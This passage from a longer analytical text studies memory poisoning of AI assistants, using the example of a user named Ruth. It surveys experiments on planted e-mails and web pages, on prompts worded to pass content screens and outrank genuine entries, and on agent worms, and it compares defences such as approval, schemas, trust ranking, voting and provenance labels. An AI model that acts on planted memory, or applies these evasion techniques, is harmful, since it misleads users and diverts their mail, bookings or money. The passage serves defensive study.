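The genuine entries seem to have hindered the attack differently in the two models. This agent adds to its context the three stored entries most similar to the question, measuring similarity by how many characters would have to change to turn one text into the other. The planted entries contained a second patient's number, which made them less similar to a question about the first. With GPT-4o-mini, genuine entries often took those places, and the planted instruction reached the context in only about 27% of attempts. With Llama, the instruction almost always reached the context,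 but the model followed the pattern of the correct examples instead.

The protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three and faced four planting attempts instead of two. The attack success rates rose to 38% and 27%.

This was a small experiment on older models, with one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder to poison. That seems too hopeful, because other patients' records would rarely displace the planted ones from the context, and an attacker could choose a patient the memory holds nothing about yet.

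Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, got very different results with a memory that was also in use. They gave five memory designs a simulated work week of e-mails, meetings and calendar entries, then sent one malicious e-mail or calendar invitation. In one scenario, a message claims that a colleague has a new e-mail address, and the agent later sends the user's mail there. Across four language models, the agents saved about 98% of the planted texts and acted on about 60%. No combination of model and design acted on less than 28%.

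The 98% figure mostly reflects how these agents work, since they write each incoming message to memory in some form. The 60% figure is more troubling. It may be that high partly because the attacker rewrote each message to resemble the request that would later retrieve it, using only public collections of e-mail as a guide. A week of genuine memories may also contain nothing that competes with a claim about one colleague's address, whereas in the hospital experiment the genuine entries concerned the same patient. Ruth's assistant could hold fifty accurate notes on her diet, but its only entry about a travel agency could be the one the company planted.

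Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text over longer periods in *MemoryDojo*. They added the text once to a tool result, let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, and counted how many later tasks the text affected. Their benchmark contains 155 sequences of sessions and covers five memory systems. When all the tasks came from one area, such as banking or travel, unoptimised text affected 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Optimising the wording for each system raised the range to 9–46%.

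The researchers then filled each agent's memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation, some 500 messages in all, before the tasks began, and drew the tasks from several areas. The planted text now affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in a system called Letta. The attacks were weaker than in comparable runs without the earlier conversations, mainly because the planted text competed with more stored text at retrieval.

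Memora was the worst-affected system in that test. The attack changed only 5.3% of its later tasks, but 45% of its runs contained at least one changed task. For a travel company that wants a sale, one altered booking in a long run of correct answers may be enough. The share of tasks alone makes the attack look almost harmless, so designers should look at both figures.

Systems also did not always retrieve the planted text they had stored. One system, Graphiti, kept nearly all the planted texts, but even without the earlier conversations it returned them in only about a third of later tasks, because it retrieves short facts about relations instead of the original episode. An agent that acted on planted text sometimes recorded what it had done, which created a second poisoned entry. If Ruth deletes the note about her regular agency, she may also need to find the record of the booking the assistant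 made because of it.

### Pages written for assistants to repeat

The travel company can influence the answers Ruth gets by publishing many pages that recommend it and waiting for her assistant to find them. This requires no hidden instruction or false entry about her. If the assistant repeats the recommendation, it is doing what she asked, which was to search the web and summarise the results. Such pages can also enter the training data of later models.

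The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model whose developers filter the network out of their training data, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which published an early investigation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. It calls this suspected tactic LLM grooming.

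Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. Later that year, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to a summary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites.

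Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little from reliable sources. They say a chatbot cites such a website because hardly anyone else has written about the subject, which can happen without successful manipulation. The choice of questions may account for much of the difference between the two tests, because questions based on the network's own claims are more likely to involve data voids. Thirteen prompts are also too few to establish a rate for chatbots in general.

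The two explanations are compatible. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to accidental exposure and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. The number of articles is evidence of the network's effort, and perhaps of its intentions, but does not show how many answers changed.

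Data voids are common in travel. If Ruth asks about a village with one guesthouse, the travel company may have written the only detailed page about how to get there, and the assistant may repeat that page's advice to fly. Even where there are several websites, one company may own most of them. A safeguard such as the median rating therefore has to count owners instead of websites, and owners can be hard to identify. About 40 of the Pravda network's websites have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, so a program relying on the names could count them as separate local sources.

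## Deciding who may write to the memory

Outside text does lasting damage only once it is in saved memory, so a designer can start by controlling what gets written there. The usual method is to grant permission to write separately from permission to read. For example, the part of Ruth's assistant that reads hotel pages could be allowed to read her user model but not change it.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested what happens when an agent loses permission to write files. Their attack was a worm, a text that gets an agent to save it and pass it on to other agents. Without write permission, the agent could still send the worm on in messages, but the worm could no longer persist in that agent. When they allowed writing and disabled messages, the worm persisted but didn't spread. They also argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, because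 whatever the agent reads affects the model that chooses its next action.

### Four policies for saving

The designer has to decide whose words can lead to an entry. The table shows whether the assistant would save each of four messages under four policies.

| What arrives | Only explicit requests | Automatic, from Ruth's messages | Anything, with Ruth's approval | Automatic, from everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
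| Ruth mentions that she doesn't eat meat | No | Yes | If she approves | Yes |
| Her dentist e-mails a new address | No | No | If she approves | Yes |
| The travel company's e-mail calls it her regular agency | No | No | If she approves | Yes |
| A prefilled link asks the assistant to remember the company | If the software takes the link's text for hers | If the software takes the link's text for hers | If she approves | Yes |

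Saving only on request can support the memory guarantee, because Ruth decides when to add each entry. Software outside the model has to find the request in what she typed, since a model that has just read a web page may mistake a sentence on the page for her request. The request also has to contain the fact to be saved. "Remember that I'm vegetarian" does, but if she types "Remember this" under the travel company's e-mail, the entry will contain words the company chose.

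The drawback is that she has to think to ask. ChatGPT worked roughly this way when its memory first appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares that version to someone who jotted down a few points and forgot the rest. The memory's entries also went out of date.

Automatic saving from Ruth's own messages would record her passing remark about meat. It supports the memory guarantee only if the program that writes the entries receives her messages and nothing else. But suppose the assistant lists three hotels and she answers, "The second one, as usual." Without the assistant's list, which contains text that hotels wrote, the program has to guess what she means or save nothing. It also can't save the dentist's new address until Ruth repeats it, and it may misread her messages without her noticing.

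Both policies trust text in the box where Ruth types, so a prefilled link can defeat them. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* advises users to check where links lead and to treat untrusted ones as carefully as program downloads. A designer can do more, because the software receives the link's text in the web address, not from Ruth's keystrokes. The software can withhold that text, and any reply based on it, from the program that writes entries. An app can usually detect pasted text too, and could treat it as outside material until she approves an entry. She would sometimes have to confirm text from her own notes unnecessarily, but mistaking a stranger's text for hers would let the stranger write to her memory.

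Under the approval policy, the software can propose an entry based on any material, but only Ruth can admit it. This supports the memory guarantee with endorsement and lets her keep the dentist's address. The policy fails when she approves something misleading. Suppose the software reads the company's e-mail about the Lisbon weekend and proposes the entry "Ruth has travelled with this agency and may book again." Ruth approves it because the first half is true and the second is hard to deny. In August the assistant treats the note as a reason to recommend the company. Ruth saw the exact words she was approving, but she couldn't have known how the assistant would use them.

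If the assistant automatically saves information from everything it reads, anyone who can put text in front of it may be able to write to its memory, so this policy gives no memory guarantee. The agents that Torres and colleagues tested worked this way and stored nearly every planted message. The policy requires no effort from Ruth, and the assistant may have the dentist's new address before she has read the e-mail. The assistant's designer has to rely on content screening, which can keep out some false entries but gives Ruth no say in what is saved.

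### A holding area for outside material

Zha and Wang propose two stores. Tool results, outside text and the model's own summaries can go only into a store of candidates, which the assistant doesn't load automatically. Software moves a candidate c into trusted memory only if it meets five conditions:

Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

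The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". The candidate must fit a schema (a fixed set of fields), come from a permitted source, and apply within a permitted scope, such as one booking. Auth (authority) is how much the candidate can make the assistant do, and TTL is how long it stays valid. Both have upper limits.

The model can propose an entry for trusted memory but can't add it. The schema rejects free-form instructions, tool permissions and rules about whom to contact. When the software later loads trusted memory, it gives the model the approved fields in a fixed format, without the original text. If the dentist's e-mail contained a hidden instruction, the address could enter trusted memory without the instruction.

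Zha and Wang do not list the fields that a personal assistant needs. For Ruth, a short list might look like this:

| Field | Accepted form | Who may propose a value | Ruth's approval | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her diet and preferred transport | Choices from fixed lists | Ruth | Her own statement | When she changes it |
| Her holiday budget | Amount in euros | Ruth | Her own statement | When she changes it |
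| Dentist's postal address | Address, for a contact she already has | The dentist, from a known e-mail account | Each change | After two years |
| A friend's diet | Choice from a fixed list | The friend, from a known e-mail account | Each change | After one year |
| Departure time of a booked train | Time, for an existing booking | The railway's booking service | Standing permission | The day after the journey |

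The memory has no field for a regular travel agency, so the company's claim stays in the holding area until the software deletes it, however often the company repeats it. Adding a "favourite companies" field that e-mail could fill would undo this protection.

The approval column has been added to Zha and Wang's design, in which any candidate that meets the five conditions can be promoted without the user's consent. The memory guarantee requires that consent because a schema checks only the form of an entry. If a thief takes over the dentist's e-mail account and sends a false address, the address will still pass the schema's check.

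Designers also have to judge which fields have low authority. A wrong postal address sends Ruth to the wrong street, but a wrong e-mail address or bank account could send her letters or money to a thief. One saving policy that Torres and colleagues tried bases each entry's risk score partly on its type, which counts as 1 for an instruction and 0.1 for contact information. Under this formula, no contact detail can score high enough to fail the risk test, although one of their own attacks is a false change of e-mail address. Such details need Ruth's confirmation through another channel, such as a phone call to a number she already has.

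Ruth's spending limits and payment permissions should stay out of the holding area. Zha and Wang seal the files that define an agent's identity and policies, so the agent can't alter them while it runs. Her limits could have the same protection if she could change them only on a settings page the model can't operate.

Fixed fields also lose information, as Zha and Wang acknowledge. "I'm vegetarian, except when my grandmother cooks" doesn't fit a list of diets, so Ruth would need a notes field that only she can fill. Existing products encourage users to save instructions as well as facts. In Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, one suggested entry is "Always give me vegetarian recipes." If an outside message proposed that sentence, Zha and Wang's schema would reject it as a free-form instruction, although "vegetarian" would fit the diet field.

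There is still little evidence for the design. Zha and Wang report that their full defence, which includes the holding area, blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting ordinary work. They tested it on one of their three agent frameworks, in their own test environment, and published no figures for delays or for useful memories that the gate rejected. They also prove that the defence stops a worm from spreading through saved files, provided that software controls every relevant read and every high-risk action. But they count promotion as one way of clearing untrusted data, so the proof doesn't cover a false address that has passed the gate, and Ruth could still be harmed by one.

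### The cost of asking for approval

Suppose the assistant proposes 40 entries a day and Ruth spends 10 seconds on each. That takes her 6 minutes 40 seconds a day, or about 41 hours a year. If the fixed fields excluded 30 of the 40 and standing permissions covered six more, the remaining four would take her 40 seconds a day, or about four hours a year. Those proportions are assumptions, and a designer would have to measure them.

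A user who spends two seconds on each request saves most of that time but provides little protection. Some of the best figures on whether people read such requests come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its coding assistant, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

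Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove users are careless, since most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but they knew someone was evaluating them.

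Ruth might be better at catching false memory entries, because she knows her own habits better than many programmers know every command. But an outsider can try repeatedly. If the company puts five false entries in front of her and she has a 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, it is practically certain. This assumes the attempts are independent, although a second odd request from the same company might make her suspicious.

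Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may more often need changing. If attention explains part of the difference, Ruth's assistant could collect proposed memory changes into one weekly list for her to review, showing the old value, the new value and the source of each, though the dentist's address might then be out of date for a few days.

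Users also look for ways to stop the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had used a mode that skips the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which give the agent broad control of a computer. A similar button for memory could turn Ruth's narrow permission for the railway into permission for everyone who e-mails her.

Anthropic replaced most requests with a classifier, a program that judges each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make this mode the default in most Claude apps. The case for automation is weaker for memory. A command that deletes a database is recognisably dangerous, but "Ruth's regular agency is this company" is harmless if true, and Ruth is the one who knows whether it is. A classifier might still stop more false entries than she would, but its approval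 doesn't mean that she endorses an entry, so it can't provide the memory guarantee.

### Memory controls in current products

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all build up information about their users without being asked, according to their makers' documents. The table summarises OpenAI's help page on memory, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

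| Product | What it remembers | What the user can inspect | What can survive deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | What she asks it to, and what it draws from chats and other sources | An editable summary, which may omit details | A saved entry, after she deletes the chat it came from |
| Claude | What she asks it to, and topics it picks out as she chats | A list of topics that she can read, edit or delete | A saved entry, after she deletes the chat it came from |
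| Gemini | Instructions she saves, and information from past chats and connected apps | Saved information and, for eligible users, an editable summary | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

Some controls do less than their names suggest. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but doesn't delete its source. Some users can return to the older list of saved memories, but that list isn't limited to what they asked ChatGPT to save, since it may also include entries ChatGPT chose itself.

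The documents only partly settle whether outside material can trigger a save. ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps. Google states that Gemini also saves and uses information from them, but that doesn't by itself show that an e-mail can create a lasting entry about the user. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a web page or tool result can prompt Claude to save something. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* does explain that chat shares its memory with Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, and that what comes up in a task carries back to chat. In experiments, however, Pulipaka and colleagues got both ChatGPT and Claude to save false memories from outside text.

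Microsoft's warning about prefilled links covers AI assistants in general, so it doesn't show how Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, decides what to save. Help Net Security reports advice to check an assistant's memory settings and delete any entry the user didn't intend to create, which helps only after a false entry has been saved.

Claude's handling of sensitive topics is a useful model for handling information from outside sources. By default, Claude doesn't save facts about subjects such as health or religion. If the user turns on saving for these subjects, a notice appears each time Claude saves such a fact, and an older mobile app that can't show the notice doesn't save the fact. Claude doesn't ask for approval before saving, but a designer could add that step and apply the same rules to every entry that doesn't come from the user's own words.

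ChatGPT already lets Ruth start a temporary chat that can use her existing memories but can't create or change any, if she chooses that option beforehand. She could open the travel company's page there and get an answer that takes her diet and budget into account, without the page being able to add anything to her memory. The protection ends if she saves the chat, because ChatGPT then treats it as a regular conversation and may remember what it contains. Claude's pause setting is less useful here because it stops Claude from both using its memory and adding to it.

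## Screening new entries and ranking them by source

A temporary chat keeps the travel company's claims out of the assistant's memory, but it also keeps out the new address of Ruth's dentist. A designer who wants the assistant to save outside material without asking Ruth each time can filter it at two points. When an entry arrives, software can screen it and refuse anything that looks like an attack. When the assistant later searches its memory, the software can rank entries from trusted sources above the rest. Neither filter gives the memory guarantee. At best, they limit how much the assistant's answers to Ruth are affected by text she hasn't endorsed.

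Karunanidhi (2026) tested both filters in *Utility Under Attack*, an August preprint. The system he tested was Aegis, an open-source memory layer made by his employer, Quantify Labs. He had an interest in a good result, but he reports that the screen missed every planted entry and that the ranking, as shipped, made no measurable difference.

### Plain false statements

LongMemEval, a benchmark for the memory of chat assistants, has 500 questions, each with its evidence somewhere in about 50 sessions of conversation. Karunanidhi loaded the conversations into Aegis, which returned the 15 best-matching entries for each question. A language model answered from those entries alone. The model's accuracy was 0.850 on the 120 questions he later attacked.

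For each of these questions, another model invented a false answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but in the planted exchange the assistant says there are 15. The exchanges reuse the question's wording to match it closely. They contain no instructions, and Karunanidhi didn't refine them by trial and error.

The 360 planted entries made up 1.2% of the memory, and they cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. The three false entries for each question all reached the model, filling 20% of the 15 places in its context, and one of them always ranked first.

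### What a screen can detect

Aegis screens new entries in up to four stages. The first checks length and format, the second looks for passwords and other sensitive data, and the third uses rules to detect typical injected commands. An optional fourth stage asks a language model whether the text is an attack.

Aegis's full screen caught 83.2% of the indirect prompt injections in a public collection. It flagged 3.5% of a set of harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks, while two other detectors flagged 42.8%. (The 1.5% in the preprint's abstract is for the first three stages alone.) The screen is good by current standards, but it refused none of the 360 false entries.

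The rules for injected commands caught none of the indirect injections. Much of the recall came instead from the check for sensitive data, which caught 62% of them because they contained text that looked like passwords. An attacker who doesn't need a password can leave such text out.

Screening works well when an attack leaves traces in the wording. In *MEMSAD* (2026), GPT-4o-mini with no special training caught all 20 sampled entries from each of three known memory attacks, including MINJA, and raised no false alarms on 50 harmless entries per attack. A wrong number of playlists leaves no such trace, because nothing in the sentences "You have 15 playlists" and "You have 20 playlists" shows which is true. Karunanidhi points out that a screen would already need to know the answer, which would make the memory unnecessary.

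Software can recognize some false entries from their content alone, such as a note that Ruth has a train on 30 February. It can also notice when a new entry conflicts with older ones, but a conflict doesn't show which entry is wrong. A new address for Ruth's dentist, for example, may be correct because the dentist has moved. Evidence from elsewhere would help, such as bank statements showing how often Ruth has paid the company.

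*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) offers a theorem to the same effect, stating that for any fixed filter that looks only at content, an attacker can always find a fluent, relevant and false entry that passes. This is too broad, because a filter that refuses everything lets no attack through. But the argument works for a filter that has to admit true statements on a subject and can't tell them from false ones, as is the case for any screen on Ruth's memory.

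Attackers can also study a screen and write documents that pass it. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, protected a collection of 2.7 million passages with a content screen, a ranking by trust and a vote among three language models. The three layers together cut the success rate of a standard attack from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the copied question from the start of each false document and added a plausible title. All 500 documents passed the screen, and the attack worked in 62% of attempts, compared with 56% with no defence.

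### How much the source should count

If the screen can't stop false statements, the ranking has to keep them away from the model. Aegis gives each entry a score:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms for matters such as age

Similarity measures how close the entry's embedding is to the question's, with 1 for a perfect match. Trust depends on the channel and is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for web pages, tool results and other outside material. The weights w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count.

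By default, w_s is 0.60 and w_t is 0.15, so an entry from Ruth's own chats gets a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An outside entry can offset that bonus by being 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175 more similar to the question. Karunanidhi's false entries borrowed the question's wording and were 0.32 more similar to it than the genuine evidence was, well above the 0.175 needed. Accuracy with the default ranking was 0.317, which is two more correct answers in 120 than with no defence.

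He then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45. The bonus became 0.245 and the margin 0.544, well above the attacker's 0.32. Accuracy rose to 0.475, and a false entry ranked first for only 2% of questions.

The drawback is that similarity can now add at most 0.45 to a score, and outside entries start 0.245 behind. The table applies both settings to two questions Ruth might ask. The similarities are invented, but the gap in the first pair is the measured 0.32.

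| Question | Entry | Similarity | Default score | Score with raised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which travel agency do I use? | Ruth, in a chat: "I book my own trains" | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| | Company's e-mail: "your regular agency" | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Where is my dentist? | Ruth, in a chat: "My dentist is always late" | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.448 |
| | Dentist's e-mail: "Our new address is ..." | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.405 |

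The default setting ranks the company's claim above Ruth's own statement. The raised setting corrects that, but it also ranks her complaint about the dentist above the dentist's address. The assistant reads only the top 15 entries, and at the raised weight every trusted entry with a similarity above about 0.46 ranks above even a perfectly matching outside entry. A memory with hundreds of entries about one person's life will often contain at least 15 such trusted entries, so the assistant would not read the outside one.

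### When the true answer comes from outside

In the first experiment, only the false entries were labelled untrusted, so the label alone identified them. Karunanidhi therefore built two more versions of the memory. In one, he relabelled some harmless conversation as untrusted, until about 94% of the untrusted material was harmless. In the other, he planted no false entries and relabelled the conversations that held the true answers as untrusted.

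| What the memory contained | Accuracy without source ranking | Accuracy with the raised weight |
|---|---|---|
| False entries, with everything else trusted | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| False entries among mostly harmless untrusted material | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| No false entries, but true answers from untrusted channels | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The recovery to 0.7000 shows that the ranking can work even when most untrusted entries are harmless. This figure probably overstates the benefit, as Karunanidhi acknowledges. None of the relabelled material held an answer, so ranking it lower also cleared away distractions.

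In the last row, no true evidence reached the model for any of the 120 questions. He had predicted this from the arithmetic before running the test. The model at least declined to answer most questions and seldom made something up. Nobody was attacking, so a test that counted only successful attacks would have missed the failure.

Few memories get all their answers from outside, but each should lose answers roughly in proportion to the share that does come from outside. If a tenth of the facts Ruth asks about came by e-mail, she would lose about a tenth of her answers, including the dentist's address and the friend who became a vegan. She would also lose the answers from a good source if a connected app cautiously marked it as untrusted. Endorsement avoids this loss because once Ruth approves an entry, the software can rank it with her own words.

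The raised weight also seems to have kept out honest untrusted entries more effectively than false ones. In the first experiment, false entries still filled 8.8% of the context, or about 1.3 of the 15 places, while the harmless untrusted entries in the second experiment filled none. Unlike the honest entries, the false ones imitated the question, so a heavy penalty on untrusted sources can favour entries written to rank highly.

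Karunanidhi tried only two values of w_t but concludes that none would be usable in this scoring formula, at least with similarities like those he measured. A margin of 0.35 would have covered the measured gap of 0.32, and a perfectly matching outside entry would then have lost only to trusted entries with similarity above 0.65. Whether enough outside facts would survive depends on how many trusted entries score that high. An attacker could probably widen the gap by tuning the wording, which his attacker never tried. The formula's arithmetic applies to any memory that adds similarity and trust in this way, but the gap was measured with one embedding model on one benchmark.

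### A cap on outside entries

Karunanidhi proposes instead to limit how many of the retrieved entries can be untrusted. Software would rank outside entries among themselves and admit the best few, without lowering their scores. The dentist's e-mail would then compete with other e-mails for a place, and Ruth's many remarks about other things couldn't push it out. As he acknowledges, nobody has built or tested this version.

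His figures suggest that the effect of a cap would depend on its size. Without a defence, false entries took three of the 15 places, so a cap of three would have removed none of them. A cap of one would have left one false entry and 14 trusted ones, which in that experiment could include the true evidence.

A low cap can exclude correct information that also comes from outside. With only one place available, an entry that gives a false address and closely imitates the wording of Ruth's question could displace the dentist's real e-mail. Even one false entry may be enough to do harm. Mohanty and colleagues cite an earlier attack, CorruptRAG, that changed answers in 86 to 98% of attempts with a single document.

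The cap is still better than the penalty, because it can't make every outside fact disappear at once. It would work best if the model also received each entry's source and could answer, "According to an e-mail from your dentist, the practice has moved." Like any ranking by source, it fails if the labels are wrong, and Louck (2026) argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that attackers can get an untrusted entry relabelled as trusted.

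### Isolating passages and voting

A cap limits the number of outside entries but not how much each can affect the answer. Some retrieval defences provably limit that effect. Researchers developed most of these defences for collections of documents and web pages, and they serve the answer guarantee.

The basic method comes from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The model answers the question separately from each passage, without seeing the others, and software combines the answers. A malicious passage can then spoil only the answer drawn from it. Suppose six honest websites say a ferry runs on Friday and three say it doesn't. One malicious page can add at most one "no" vote, so the result stays "yes" by six to four. In general, the result is safe if the winning answer's lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of malicious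 passages.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently. Xiang and colleagues extract keywords from the separate answers and have the model write a final answer from the frequent ones. In another version, they combine next-word probabilities.

In tests with one malicious passage among ten, the defence provably kept the answer correct for 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions. For questions with short written answers, the figure was 26 to 38%, compared with ordinary accuracy of 53 to 71% without an attack. The guarantee holds for any text the attacker might write, even with full knowledge of the defence. With five malicious passages in ten, it covers no questions.

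*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the original text. It also gets a separate answer from each page, but then uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It gives the first model the full text of the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one whose pages the search engine ranked higher.

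One test of this method used questions about recent news, with GPT-4o-mini and one malicious page in ten. Accuracy was 76% without an attack, 70% when the malicious page ranked first and 76% when it ranked last. The undefended system scored 77%, 49% and 64% in the same three cases. The method also did much better than keyword voting on biographies, where the model has to write several sentences.

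Shen and colleagues treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation, while Xiang and colleagues exclude rank from their reasoning because attackers can influence it. Trusting rank is reasonable for web search but not for a personal memory, where rank usually means similarity to the question and Karunanidhi's false entries ranked first every time.

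Voting also protects only if each vote rests on different evidence. Mohanty and colleagues gave three models from different companies the same passages. As the share of false passages grew, the models agreed more, reaching an agreement of 0.96 while the attack succeeded in almost 99% of cases. The researchers had calculated that their defence would hold until half the passages were false, but the measured limit in one collection was 21%.

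Other recent defences remove passages before the model reads them. *RAGSentinel* (2026) assumes that most passages are honest and discards those that pull the model in a different direction from the rest. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for groups of suspiciously similar passages, which helps catch a travel company that publishes the same claim on twenty websites. It works less well when false passages are few, and it can mistake honest agreement for coordination. *PRA-RAG* (2026) proves a limit on how far malicious passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text, as represented by embeddings, but opposite claims such as "has a room on Friday" and "has no room on Friday" may have similar embeddings.

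*Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes a system that gives fewer false answers but leaves more questions unanswered. The model that writes the answer never sees the passages. It sees only claims, which another model has checked against several sources. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, compared with 14.3% for Xiang and colleagues' method and 27.5% with no defence. But even without an attack, the system answered only 60% of questions.

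### Facts that the memory holds only once

Sharma adapts voting to an agent's memory, where entries keep arriving and an attacker may be an ordinary user. The software first checks that each entry carries a valid signature from the system that wrote it, which stops anyone who writes directly to the database. To limit the damage from signed but false entries, it retrieves 20 candidates and draws five at random. The model answers from those five, and the software repeats the draw until it has five answers. A second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the software uses the most common label.

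With one false entry among the 20, each draw includes it with a probability of 5/20, or 0.25. To win, the false entry has to be in at least three of the five draws:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

An attacker with one entry should therefore succeed at most 10.4% of the time, and Sharma measured 8.0% in 450 trials. The bound rises to 40.2% for two false entries and 68.4% for three, the number Karunanidhi planted per question. Keeping the bound under 10% for three false entries would take 57 candidates. A rival method with no proved bound did better in the same test, holding the single-entry attack to 3.8%.

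| Defence | What the proof promises | What has to be true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | For the questions it covers, the answer stays correct whatever the malicious passages contain | Useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones by enough to decide the vote | 1.2 to 3.7 times the response time |
| Shen and colleagues | The model reads no malicious page, with a probability that approaches certainty as the number of pages grows | At most a fifth of the pages are malicious, and the contradiction checker seldom errs | A separate answer for each page, and a comparison of every pair |
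| Sharma | The chance of a false answer stays below a calculated limit | Few false entries reach the candidates, and the second model labels answers correctly | 10 model calls instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions down from 90% to 85% |

The labelling step is a weak point in Sharma's design. Each test scenario specified the correct answer and the false one in advance, but no such answer key exists for Ruth's life. A working version would have to group answers by meaning without knowing which is right.

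A more serious problem for a personal memory is that the calculation that limits one false entry applies equally to a true one. If Ruth's memory holds her dentist's address in a single entry, that entry appears in three or more of the five draws only about 10% of the time, so most of the answers would usually be some form of "I don't know". Sharma measured a much smaller loss, probably because the test questions didn't depend on a single entry.

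Voting suits public facts that several independent websites can confirm, such as a ferry timetable. Most facts about Ruth have one source, either Ruth herself or the person who wrote to her. A designer could use voting for what the assistant reads on the web and endorsement for what it stores about Ruth. Neither method covers a fact that appears on only one website, such as whether the village guesthouse has a room.

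## Recording where each entry came from

A ranking by source, a holding area and an approval screen all depend on knowing which entries came from outside. When the software writes an entry, it sets the origin label according to the channel the information came through, regardless of what the text says. An entry from an e-mail that begins "Confirmed by Ruth" still gets the label for e-mail.

Louck, in a preprint of June 2026, uses four labels and ties each to what an entry may do.

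| Origin | What the entry may do | Example from Ruth's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Justify an act such as a payment | "My holiday budget is 900 euros" |
| A trusted tool | Justify an act such as a payment | A departure time from the railway's booking service |
| The assistant itself | Inform an answer | Its own note that Ruth tends to travel in June |
| Anything else from outside | Appear in an answer, with its source | The travel company's claim to be her regular agency |

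The software has to authenticate the channel for the labels to be right. For example, it can require the railway's server to sign its replies or to prove its identity when it connects. On the user's channel, it also has to separate what the user typed from pasted text and text prefilled by a link.

The label then passes to everything the system derives from the entry, and a mixture takes the label of its least trusted part. This is Biba's low-water-mark policy applied to entries instead of programs. If the assistant summarises one of Ruth's messages together with the company's e-mail, the summary is untrusted, however harmless it looks. Under Louck's rule, if the software can't see a tool's inner workings, the label on the tool's output depends only on what went in, so a trusted translation service that receives a stranger's web page returns an untrusted translation. *Memory Provenance Laundering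 in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the underlying principle non-amplification, meaning that a summary may not gain authority that its sources lacked.

### How ordinary summaries lose the source

Memory software often breaks this principle even without an attacker. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. In one, the user states it herself. In the other, it comes from a third party's report, a tool or the assistant's own suggestion, and she never adopts it. The researchers combined seven ways of writing memories with seven language models and checked what each combination saved.

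In 48 of the 49 combinations, the software saved some unadopted claims with more authority than their source allowed. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it saved none of those claims. On average, the software saved 26.0% of the unadopted claims and gave too much authority to about two thirds of those it saved (17.8% of all unadopted claims).

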